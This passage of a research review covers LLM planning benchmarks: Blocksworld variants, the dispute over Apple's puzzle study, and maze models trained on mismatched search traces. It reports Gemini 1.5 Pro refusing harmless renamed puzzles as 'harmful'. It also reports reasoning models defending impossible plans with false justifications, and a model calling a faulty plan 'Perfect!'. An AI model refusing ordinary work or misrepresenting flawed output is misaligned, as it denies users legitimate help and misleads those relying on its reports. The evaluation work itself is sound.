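| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
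| GPT-4-Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 101 | – | – |

The best score on ordinary Blocksworld had risen from 35% to 62.6% since GPT-4's release. On Mystery Blocksworld, no model reached 5%, and GPT-4 still had the highest score. The newer models' gains on Blocksworld did not extend to the same problems under other names. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery Blocksworld score because it refused to answer, on the grounds that doing so would be harmful. The problems' vocabulary of attacks and pain may have caused the refusal.

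A worked example lowered most models' scores on the ordinary problems, and Llama 3 70B's score fell from 205 to 76. On the renamed problems an example usually helped, but the scores were too low to conclude much from this.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Zero-shot, o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 ordinary instances. The group later tested R1 on the same problems, as well as on scheduling tasks, for the journal version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025). The leaderboard in the group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, lists these percentages of valid plans, including those for o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model:

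| Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 600 instances | 97.8 | 56.6 | 99.1 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, 600 instances | 52.8 | 19.1 | 43.3 |
| Random strings, 600 instances | 37.3 | 3.5 | 25.8 |
| Larger Blocksworld, 110 instances | 23.6 | 10.0 | 53.6 |

Kambhampati and colleagues report slightly lower scores for R1, 97% on Blocksworld and 42.6% on Mystery Blocksworld. o1-mini did worse on ordinary Blocksworld than two standard models, so reinforcement learning did not guarantee a high score.

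The o1 models did not always write their plans in the requested format, so the group used GPT-4o-mini to translate the plans into PDDL before checking them. The translation could occasionally fix a faulty plan or break a correct one, but hardly often enough to matter for differences this large.

The group made up a new set of random strings in case the misleading words had appeared in o1-preview's training data. The 224 valid plans o1-preview wrote with these strings are the study's best evidence that it could work from stated rules, because no text on the web connects the strings with blocks. GPT-4 had solved none of its random-string problems zero-shot.

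But o1-preview's scores depended heavily on the names, which should make no difference to a system that follows the rules. If a plan has six actions and errors are independent, its three scores correspond to about one mistake in 270 actions with ordinary names, one in 10 with misleading words and one in 7 with random strings. Part of the drop from misleading words to random strings may come from the prompt, which stated the rules in PDDL, while the Mystery prompt used English. The group again had no version with short, neutral labels.

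A worked example lowered o1-preview's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 317 to 247, though it had raised most standard models' scores. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that o1-preview was adapting solved examples.

### Larger problems

The group also tested o1-preview on 110 Blocksworld problems that used the ordinary names and had 6 to 20 blocks, with shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. It solved only 26, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions.

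o1-preview's accuracy fell more on larger problems than a constant error rate per action would predict. At the accuracy per action it showed on small problems, it would have solved between 86% and 93% of the larger ones. It solved 23.6%, which for plans of 30 actions corresponds to a mistake in about one action in 21. Bohnet and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemini showed a similar drop, from 96% on problems of the size it had trained on to 34% on problems of 8 to 20 blocks. Training on small Blocksworld problems could explain why o1's results were similar, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its training included them.

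Two features of the test may have made the fall steeper. The leaderboard lists the larger problems as PDDL and the small ones as English, and in 2023 switching from English to PDDL had by itself halved GPT-4's zero-shot score. OpenAI also seems to have limited how long o1-preview could reason. On Mystery Blocksworld, Valmeekam and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens rose with the length of the shortest plan, as expected of a system that works step by step, but also that it levelled off. A model that has to stop halfway through a long problem can only guess the rest, and they acknowledged that a cap might be lowering the model's best performance.

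R1 solved 59 of the same 110 problems, more than twice as many as o1-preview, although it did worse on both renamed sets. Success with unfamiliar names therefore doesn't predict success on larger problems. R1's score also fell further than slips alone would explain. Given its accuracy on small problems, slips would have left it with at least 94% on the large ones. Models have since become much better at long plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the strongest conventional planner in its comparison.

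### Goals that no plan can reach

When OpenAI launched o1, it claimed that the model could now identify unsolvable problems. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the small instances unsolvable by adding one more "x is on y" condition to each goal, as in the circular tower of A, B and C.

The prompts stated everything in PDDL, because English leaves room for quibbles. A model could say that A is "on" B when C sits between them, and so make a contradictory goal look achievable. The answers fell into three groups:

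| Answer to an unsolvable problem | Ordinary names | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Returns an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Writes a full plan | 54% | 79% |

The group counted empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds at the start. Some of them could instead be read as a sign that the model had found no plan. But in over half the cases, o1-preview wrote a non-empty plan for a self-contradictory goal. Kambhampati and colleagues add that reasoning models sometimes defend such plans with elaborate and plainly false justifications, which could mislead a user who has no validator.

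With ordinary names, o1-preview never called a solvable problem impossible. This was an advance on earlier models, which according to the group generally did not give this answer at all, although GPT-3.5 had given it for most renamed problems in 2023. With random strings as names, o1-preview's claims that a problem was impossible were almost worthless. It called 16% of the unsolvable problems impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones, and with only 100 unsolvable problems that difference could easily be due to chance.

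In 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested standard models, but not reasoning models, on impossible tasks. The models rarely noticed that a task had no solution. The ten unsolvable tasks were solvable ones with small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city. The best combinations of model and method recognised four of the ten as unsolvable, and the agents with a critic recognised none.

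Reasoning models did take part in a test by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, whose tasks involve choosing and using software tools. The researchers made 400 impossible tasks out of 100 possible ones, by adding contradictory constraints, leaving out information, removing a necessary tool or making a needed image inaccessible. These are the percentages of tasks that some of the models correctly refused:

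| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

Tasks with contradictory constraints are the closest here to a circular tower, and on those GPT-5 was only two points ahead of GPT-4o, a standard model from 2024. Its lead was much larger when a tool was missing or an image was inaccessible. These tasks are very different from classical planning, though. GPT-4o scored 78% on contradictory constraints, but with a plain prompt it recognised only one of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' ten unsolvable tasks. A contradiction stated in a request is much easier to notice than one that can be found only by working out what the actions can do. In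 Sun and colleagues' benchmark, language models rather than a validator judged the answers, and refusal rates on impossible tasks don't measure how often a model refuses possible ones.

### Domains other than Blocksworld

Because Blocksworld can be solved without search, other domains are a better test of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, tried six domains at the University of Texas at Austin, with about ten problems in each. These are the percentages solved:

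| Domain | GPT-4 | o1-mini | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Tyreworld (changing wheels) | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Grippers (carrying balls between rooms) | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Termes (building structures from blocks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten problems is a very small sample, since a model that can solve a quarter of the problems in a domain would still fail all ten about one time in eighteen. Even so, the difference between the two halves of the table is striking.

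Floortile is the most useful hard domain for distinguishing the skills that planning needs. Robots paint tiles black or white and cannot step on a painted tile, so a robot that paints in the wrong order traps itself. In Blocksworld, by contrast, the hand can always undo a move. GPT-4 broke a rule in nine of its ten Floortile plans, mostly by painting the tile the robot was standing on. o1-preview broke a rule in only three. Its other seven plans followed the rules but did not finish the floor, which suggests that its training had improved rule-following more than looking ahead. In Barman and Termes, o1-preview broke a rule in every plan.

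Its one failure in Grippers was on a problem where both balls were already in the right room, so the correct plan was to do nothing. GPT-4 and o1-mini got this right, but the larger model misread the goal and carried the balls away.

### Cost and time

Standard models take about the same time on easy and hard problems if the answers are equally long. The time reasoning models take varies a great deal, and users of o1 paid for the hidden reasoning tokens as well as the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues spent $1,897.55 on the o1 models in less than a week. The price per 100 problems was $42.12 for o1-preview, $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 later cost $2.07 per 100 problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's price, for similar accuracy on ordinary Blocksworld, so the high price was not inherent in the method.

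The planner Fast Downward solved every one of the 600-instance sets on a personal computer, at practically no cost:

| Average seconds per problem | o1-preview | o1-mini | Fast Downward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 40.4 | 10.8 | 0.27 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 83.4 | 35.5 | 0.27 |
| Random strings | 111.1 | – | 0.27 |

By these averages, the planner was between 150 and 420 times as fast, or two to three orders of magnitude, though the group describes it as "many orders of magnitude faster". It also took the same time whatever the names were, while o1-preview took nearly three times as long with random strings as with ordinary words. Anyone with a PDDL description of the problem has no reason to pay for o1. When the description exists only in English, the group suggests having a cheap standard model translate it into PDDL for a planner, or using such a model in a loop with a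 validator.

In the journal version, Valmeekam and colleagues report a case study in which other methods did as well as o1 for the same money. The group's earlier figures for GPT-4 suggest that this depends on the problem. One o1-preview answer cost about as much as 23 from GPT-4. When VAL was used to pick from 25 GPT-4 answers, GPT-4 solved 72% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, which was behind o1-preview but not hopelessly so. It solved only 14% of the renamed problems, so extra attempts did not give it what o1-preview had gained from training.

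Placing o1 in a loop with a validator raised its accuracy further, although OpenAI had advised users to keep prompts simple. Kambhampati and colleagues think the proper role of reasoning models is to supply better guesses for a sound validator to check.

### Approximate retrieval or approximate reasoning

Valmeekam and colleagues had described standard models as approximate retrievers. In the September 2024 paper, they wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained to be "an approximate reasoner", and treated it as a fundamentally different kind of system. They guessed that it worked a little like the Go program AlphaGo, but chose pieces of reasoning instead of moves, and that it might try several continuations before settling on one.

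R1 weakened the case that o1 was fundamentally different, because it did about as well as o1 on small Blocksworld problems while using an ordinary architecture and writing a single stream of text. By April 2025 Kambhampati and colleagues had partly returned to their earlier view. They suggested that reinforcement learning is "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval", meaning that the checking program does the reasoning during training and the model gradually learns to produce text that would pass the check. They wrote that it was still undecided whether reasoning models had got beyond approximate retrieval.

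The o1 results don't fit cleanly with either retrieval or reasoning from the rules. Retrieval should have failed almost completely on the new random strings, and it is hard to see how matching familiar phrases could produce 224 valid plans. A system reasoning from the rules should have lost little accuracy when the names changed, and should have detected a contradiction in a goal more often than about one time in four. The steep drop in accuracy on larger problems also looks like retrieval, though a cap on reasoning length could cause the same drop in a system that reasons. "Approximate reasoner" seems a fair name for a model that can use rules it has never seen but makes a mistake about every seven actions. The tests were run on a preview version over one week, so they give only a lower limit on what the finished o1 could do.

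The idea of compiled reasoning is harder to assess because it depends on what the model has stored. The model may have learned a general routine for checking an action's conditions and updating the state. Applying that routine to meaningless strings would be reasoning from the rules by any ordinary standard, wherever the routine came from. Or the model may have learned a lot about stacking blocks, and succeed with strange names only when it recognises the blocks behind them. Both would produce valid plans, so checking the plans with VAL cannot distinguish between them. o1's reasoning traces might have helped, but OpenAI kept them hidden.

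## Apple's puzzle experiments and the dispute over them (2025)

o1-preview's low score on larger Blocksworld problems was hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have capped the model's reasoning. In June 2025 a group at Apple studied the effect of size more directly. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles in ever larger versions, and accuracy on all four eventually fell to zero. They concluded that the models had failed to develop "generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". The paper received wide press coverage. Critics soon objected that the models had run out of room to answer and that some of the puzzles had no solution. A revision in November 2025 replies to them and drops the most disputed problems.

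### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because exam results were hard to interpret. People did better on the 2025 edition of one American mathematics exam than on the 2024 edition, but the models did worse, possibly because their training data included the 2024 problems (contamination).

All four puzzles are classical planning problems, and a number *N* sets the size of each:

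- **Tower of Hanoi** has *N* disks and needs at least 2^*N* − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping** has *N* red and *N* blue checkers at opposite ends of a line, with one empty space between them. The two colours must swap sides. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing** has *N* actors and their *N* agents, who share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more.
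- **Blocks World** is Blocksworld with room for only three stacks. The *N* blocks start in two stacks and must end up interleaved in one. With so little room, the table-first method does not work.

A simulator checked the answers, which did not have to be as short as possible.

### Three regimes

The main comparison paired each of two reasoning models with a standard model built on the same network: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Answers could run to 64,000 tokens. The group collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. Each size has one fixed start and goal, so these were 25 attempts at the same problem.

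On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models were ahead, even when the standard models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On the largest puzzles both kinds failed completely. The reasoning models' accuracy reached zero, or came close to it, at these sizes:

| Puzzle | Size |
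| --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks |

Solution length does not explain the differences between puzzles. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed on River Crossing with three pairs, typically making its first mistake at about the fourth crossing. Halfway through the shortest River Crossing solution, an actor and agent who have already crossed must row back together. As in the three-block example, a solver that only makes moves that look like progress gets stuck.

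One of Claude's reasoning traces shows a more basic difficulty. With only two actor-agent pairs, Claude rejected several legal crossings because it treated an agent on the opposite bank as present. It then settled on a five-crossing plan and called it "Perfect!", although the third crossing leaves an actor with the wrong agent.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. This explanation may be right, but it weakens their claim that the puzzles avoid contamination. If a lack of familiarity explains the low score on River Crossing, familiarity may also explain the high score on the Tower of Hanoi.

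### Shorter reasoning on the hardest puzzles

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning traces. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the traces became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. They shortened most in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model the group also tested, and less in Claude.

The researchers also ran every complete solution in Claude's traces through the simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. In one trace, it worked out the three moves for two disks and then went over the same answer six more times. On medium-sized puzzles, the correct solutions came late, after many wrong ones. With eight or more disks, the traces contained almost no correct solutions.

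The Apple group interprets the shorter traces as a sign of a fundamental limit on what reasoning models can gain from more computation. Training could also explain them. Reinforcement learning gives no reward for a long trace that ends in a wrong answer, so a model may learn to write less on problems it rarely solves. Different training could change that.

### Supplying the algorithm

To separate finding a method from carrying it out, Shojaee and colleagues added solution pseudocode to the prompts for two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. For the Tower of Hanoi, the procedure was to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, and then move the others on top of it, applying the same procedure to each smaller stack. In both puzzles, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size as without the pseudocode. Following a method should take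 much less computation than discovering one, so they concluded that the models were poor at executing logical steps.

Neither prompt was a good test of this. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is in many programming textbooks, so supplying it probably gave the models no new information. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping tries every possible move for each checker in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to do the whole search. The paper nevertheless describes it as a list of prescribed steps.

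### Whether the models ran out of room

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply. Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it. The comment's first objection is about the length of the answers. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison also had the impression that the puzzles grow until a model runs out of output tokens.

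The numbers do not support this explanation for the sizes at which the models began to fail. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for twelve. It first exceeds the limit of 64,000 at thirteen disks, where it takes about 82,000. An early draft of the comment put this threshold at six or seven disks because it assumed that the models rewrote the whole list after every move. Readers pointed out that they did not, and the published version acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit.

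Lawsen then argues that the models chose to stop. In one replication, a model's answer broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such stops explain some missing answers, but Shojaee and colleagues reply that most failures were wrong moves made early. The first wrong move typically came around move 100 with ten disks, after perhaps a thousand tokens of the answer, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than twelve disks.

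Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached, so no single answer had to be long. Over ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also wrote less per request on the largest puzzles, although each request asked for the same number of moves, so avoiding a long answer is unlikely to explain the drop. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. Their moves were mostly legal, but they got stuck in loops.

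### Crossings that nobody could make

Lawsen's second objection was correct. The original experiments included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Apple's researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

In the revision, the researchers drop these puzzles without saying that they were impossible. They write that with six or more pairs the puzzle needs a boat that holds four, which changes its structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They add that their main finding stands because most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved. This is a fair defence of the result but does not justify the original test. The follow-up *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids the problem by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which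 can be solved at every size.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty when the boat held two, including at the sizes where the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and few sequences of crossings solve them.

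The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle requires no search if the boat holds four. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so everyone stays with their own agent. Repeating this gets all 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. The result still shows that a reasoning model could write nearly 200 correct moves in one answer when the pattern was simple.

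### Programs instead of move lists

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. They succeeded nearly every time, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable percentages, but nobody seriously disputes that these models can write the program.

Shojaee and colleagues object that such a program is probably in the training data. They compare asking for one to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Their point is reasonable, since writing out a famous algorithm is no evidence of planning. But it also undermines their use of the Tower of Hanoi, because a long move list is no better evidence of planning if the model already knows the method. The list does test whether the model can apply the method hundreds of times without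 a mistake.

Lawsen also pointed out that the Blocks World prompt required the *minimum* sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instruction would have attempted a much harder problem than the one Apple's group scored. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

### Long execution and reasoning

The Tower of Hanoi results measure whether a model can make hundreds of moves without an error. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every move, its eight-disk result would imply about one error in 150 moves. At that rate, it would solve nine disks only 3% of the time, and all of 25 attempts would fail nearly half the time. The drop to zero therefore does not show that the model's method broke down at nine disks.

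Other results fit a constant error rate less well. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The researchers also ran R1 at temperature 0 to test whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse. It failed at eight disks instead of nine. But at that setting the test amounts to little more than a single attempt at each size, and the model can still make mistakes.

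A stronger test has the model make only one move per call. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small standard model, on the Tower of Hanoi this way. They gave it a written strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move. A program passed the resulting position to the next call. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks.

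They then added voting. The program asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, discarding any response that was badly formatted or unusually long. If the model is right with probability *p* on each vote, errors are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting all *s* moves right is

P(success) = [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*]^(−*s*)

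A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. With one error per thousand answers and no voting, success is practically impossible. Requiring each answer to win by three votes raises the chance of success to about 99.9%. In the actual run, the system used this rule and made every move correctly.

People supplied the strategy here and a program kept track of the position, so the result is not comparable to Apple's test. It shows that each move remains easy however many disks there are, so a model can fail on a long list of moves through unreliability alone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same pattern on another task. Nearly all the models tested did the first step almost perfectly, but their accuracy declined over many steps even though they had the plan. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps.

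Checker Jumping is harder to solve one move at a time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from Apple and EPFL in Switzerland, supplied a strategy for avoiding dead ends, which the earlier pseudocode had not. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 then made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, and voting could not correct those errors. In those errors, the models had usually chosen the right move but miscopied the board. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini would leave out a red checker and GPT-5.2 would add a blue one.

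Failure on the Tower of Hanoi or on large Checker Jumping puzzles is therefore weak evidence that the models do not reason. River Crossing with three pairs is better evidence for the Apple group, because 11 crossings leave little room for small errors to accumulate and the traces show models plainly misreading the rule. But that result applies to particular models from early 2025, and within months Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle such puzzles.

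A broader complaint is that results on the puzzles may not generalize to other kinds of reasoning. Goedecke, a software developer who tried some of Apple's prompts on R1, calls the choice of puzzles a case of the streetlight effect, because they are easy to generate at any size but not necessarily good examples of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

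### Later models on the same puzzles

Newer models do better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, without help, solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size. This average does not show the size at which the model began to fail.

Pushkin and Abbé got GPT-5.2 to solve Checker Jumping with 16 checkers of each colour in every run, and with 17 in 80% of runs. The larger puzzle takes 323 moves, while the models Apple tested had failed on one that takes 24 moves. However, GPT-5.2 had the strategy in its prompt and worked through many separate calls. When its answers for a step disagreed, the system had it predict eight steps ahead from the current and previous positions, and took a vote on the disputed step. Solutions with 17 checkers of each colour used about 43 million tokens on average.

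Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. The models had to give a complete answer from a single prompt. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. Both also did well on River Crossing, where the other models often failed from the second of six difficulty levels. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth.

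Utsho and colleagues argue, like the Apple group, that real reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles grow, and that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. Their own compounding-error formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this, because even a small, constant error rate produces a collapse over a range of a few disks. They also count incomplete answers as collapses, so output length may again explain some of the failures. The study dates from April 2026 and does not cover the strongest models of late 2026. In planning-competition domains, frontier models have now written valid plans of several hundred actions.

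## Small models trained on mismatched search traces (2025)

Apple's researchers could check the solutions in Claude's reasoning traces with a simulator, but no program can reliably check the English around them, so when a reasoning model writes pages of text and then a correct plan, it is hard to tell whether the text produced the plan. In May 2025 the Arizona State group trained small models to write a search log before each answer, because a program can check such a log line by line. Models trained on logs from the wrong mazes always wrote invalid logs, but they solved about as many mazes as models trained on the correct logs.

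### A search that a program can check

The models had to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid of open cells and walls. This is a simple classical planning problem, in which the state is the current cell and each action is a move to a neighbouring open cell.

A* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm from 1968, keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds *g*, the number of steps from the start, to *h*, an estimate of the steps remaining. In these experiments, *h* was the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total, moves it to a closed list and adds its new neighbours to the open list. Once it moves the goal to the closed list, it traces its steps back to the start, which gives a shortest path.

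In this small maze, S is the start, G the goal and # a wall:

```
. S # .
. . . G
```

With columns numbered from the left and rows from the top, the search takes four steps:

| Step | Cell closed | Cells added to the open list, with *g* + *h* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1), the start | (1, 1): 1 + 4 = 5; (2, 2): 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 2): 2 + 3 = 5; (3, 2): 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (4, 2): 3 + 0 = 3 |
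| 4 | (4, 2), the goal | – |

The two cells on the left have totals of 5, so A* never explores them.

A trace lists these operations in order, using "create" when a cell joins the open list and "close" when it moves to the closed list. The group's checker replays the trace. It would reject a trace that created a cell at the wall (3, 1) or closed (1, 1) while (2, 2), which had a lower total, was still open. A trace is valid if no operation breaks the rules and the search reaches the goal. The path is checked separately, so a model can write an invalid trace and then a valid plan, or a valid trace and then an invalid plan.

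### Correct, swapped and missing traces

The group used the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small open model, but started from random parameters, so the models had no earlier training on web text. The group also cut the vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. The models were trained on 50,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm.

One model learned to write the correct A* trace for each maze and then the path. For a second model, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so this model learned to write the log of a search through an unrelated maze, with a different start and goal, and then the correct path through the given maze. A third model learned to write only the path.

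The researchers tested each model on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators. Kruskal's algorithm makes mazes much like Wilson's. Depth-first generation tends to make long corridors, a drunkard's walk carves out open caves, and the last method scatters walls at random. These are the percentages of valid plans, with the share of the correctly trained model's valid plans that followed a valid trace:

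| Mazes | No traces | Swapped traces | Correct traces | Valid traces, correctly trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson (familiar) | 4.0 | 51.6 | 50.1 | 95.2 |
| Kruskal | 2.1 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 96.2 |
| Depth-first | 2.8 | 41.7 | 30.8 | 82.1 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.0 | 26.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Scattered walls | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |

The model trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces on any kind of maze. Its traces typically began by exploring a cell other than the start, or ran into a wall.

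Even the correctly trained model sometimes reached a valid plan after an invalid trace. On the drunkard's-walk mazes, only one of its 25 valid plans followed a valid trace. But a single error makes a long trace invalid and can still leave the path valid, so this result is weaker evidence of a disconnection between trace and plan than it looks. The error breakdown for a later correctly trained model is stronger evidence. In 8% of its answers, the search followed the rules but the model then wrote a path that did not match it.

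The apparent advantage of swapped traces over correct ones is not reliable. When the researchers shuffled the traces differently, the swapped model's score on Wilson mazes dropped from 51.6% to 41.5%. When they trained on mazes with scattered walls instead, correct traces did twice as well as swapped ones on new mazes of that kind (47.0% against 23.4%), but in a later, larger run swapped traces did better (89.1% against 56.2%). The model trained on correct traces got worse with ten times as many Wilson mazes, falling to 31.9%, which suggests a problem with its training. The result that needs explaining is that the swapped models solved far more mazes than the model without traces in the Wilson runs.

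The group also tried Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. On puzzles longer than the training average, the model trained without traces solved 18.1%, while the model trained on correct traces solved 1.1% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 2.3%. The researchers count this as support for their view, but both kinds of trace made the model much worse, so the experiment can't show why traces help.

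### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

For the 2026 journal version of the study, the group also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, and lower when the two were mixed. The researchers suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, regardless of what the pattern means.

The dip also fits a less radical explanation. A model can learn to use its traces if they are always correct in training, or to ignore them and work out the path from the maze if they are always irrelevant. When the training traces are mixed, nothing indicates in advance how much the model should rely on the trace it is writing. If this is right, the content of a trace does matter when a model has learned to depend on it.

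The researchers then gave the mixed models further training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek's R1, which rewarded correct solutions and not valid traces. These are the results on Wilson mazes, from newly trained models whose scores are not directly comparable with those above:

| Swapped traces in training data | Valid plans, before → after | Valid traces among valid plans, before → after |
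| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| 50% | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

Rewarding answers evidently does not ensure that the steps before them are correct. Plans improved in all three models, but traces improved in one and got worse in two. The model that solved the most mazes after training produced the fewest valid traces. For models trained only on correct traces, the share of error-free traces rose from 43% to 48% in one case and fell from 40% to 33% in another.

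### The case against reading traces as thought

In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) generalize from these and similar results. They accept that traces raise accuracy but claim that traces "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning". When a trace reads like sound reasoning, they argue, this may be a coincidence, because the training data contain so much human reasoning to imitate. They therefore think that users should check a model's answers with a validator and not treat its traces as evidence.

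The group applies the same argument to trace length, which researchers often treat as a measure of effort. They tested a model trained on complicated mazes on grids where the start and goal lay in open space. A* would need very little searching there, but the model often failed and wrote extremely long traces, sometimes until it reached its length limit. Apple's group had interpreted shorter traces on the hardest puzzles as a sign of limited reasoning. The maze result weakens that interpretation, since trace length can depend on how closely a problem resembles the training data.

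Part of the argument concerns harm to users. In an experiment, showing people a trace or a summary of one made them trust the model's answer more, whether or not it was right. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion study on question answering, compared several kinds of trace as training data for small web-trained models. R1's rambling traces generally produced the most accurate models, but Kambhampati and colleagues report that readers rated those traces the least interpretable.

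To explain why meaningless text might help, the position paper suggests that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* such that

P(correct answer given *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer given *T*)

and training teaches the model to produce such text for itself. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. The proposal is compatible with the maze results, but the inequality only restates the fact that traces help. It doesn't predict which texts will work, and a correct chain of reasoning would satisfy it as well as nonsense.

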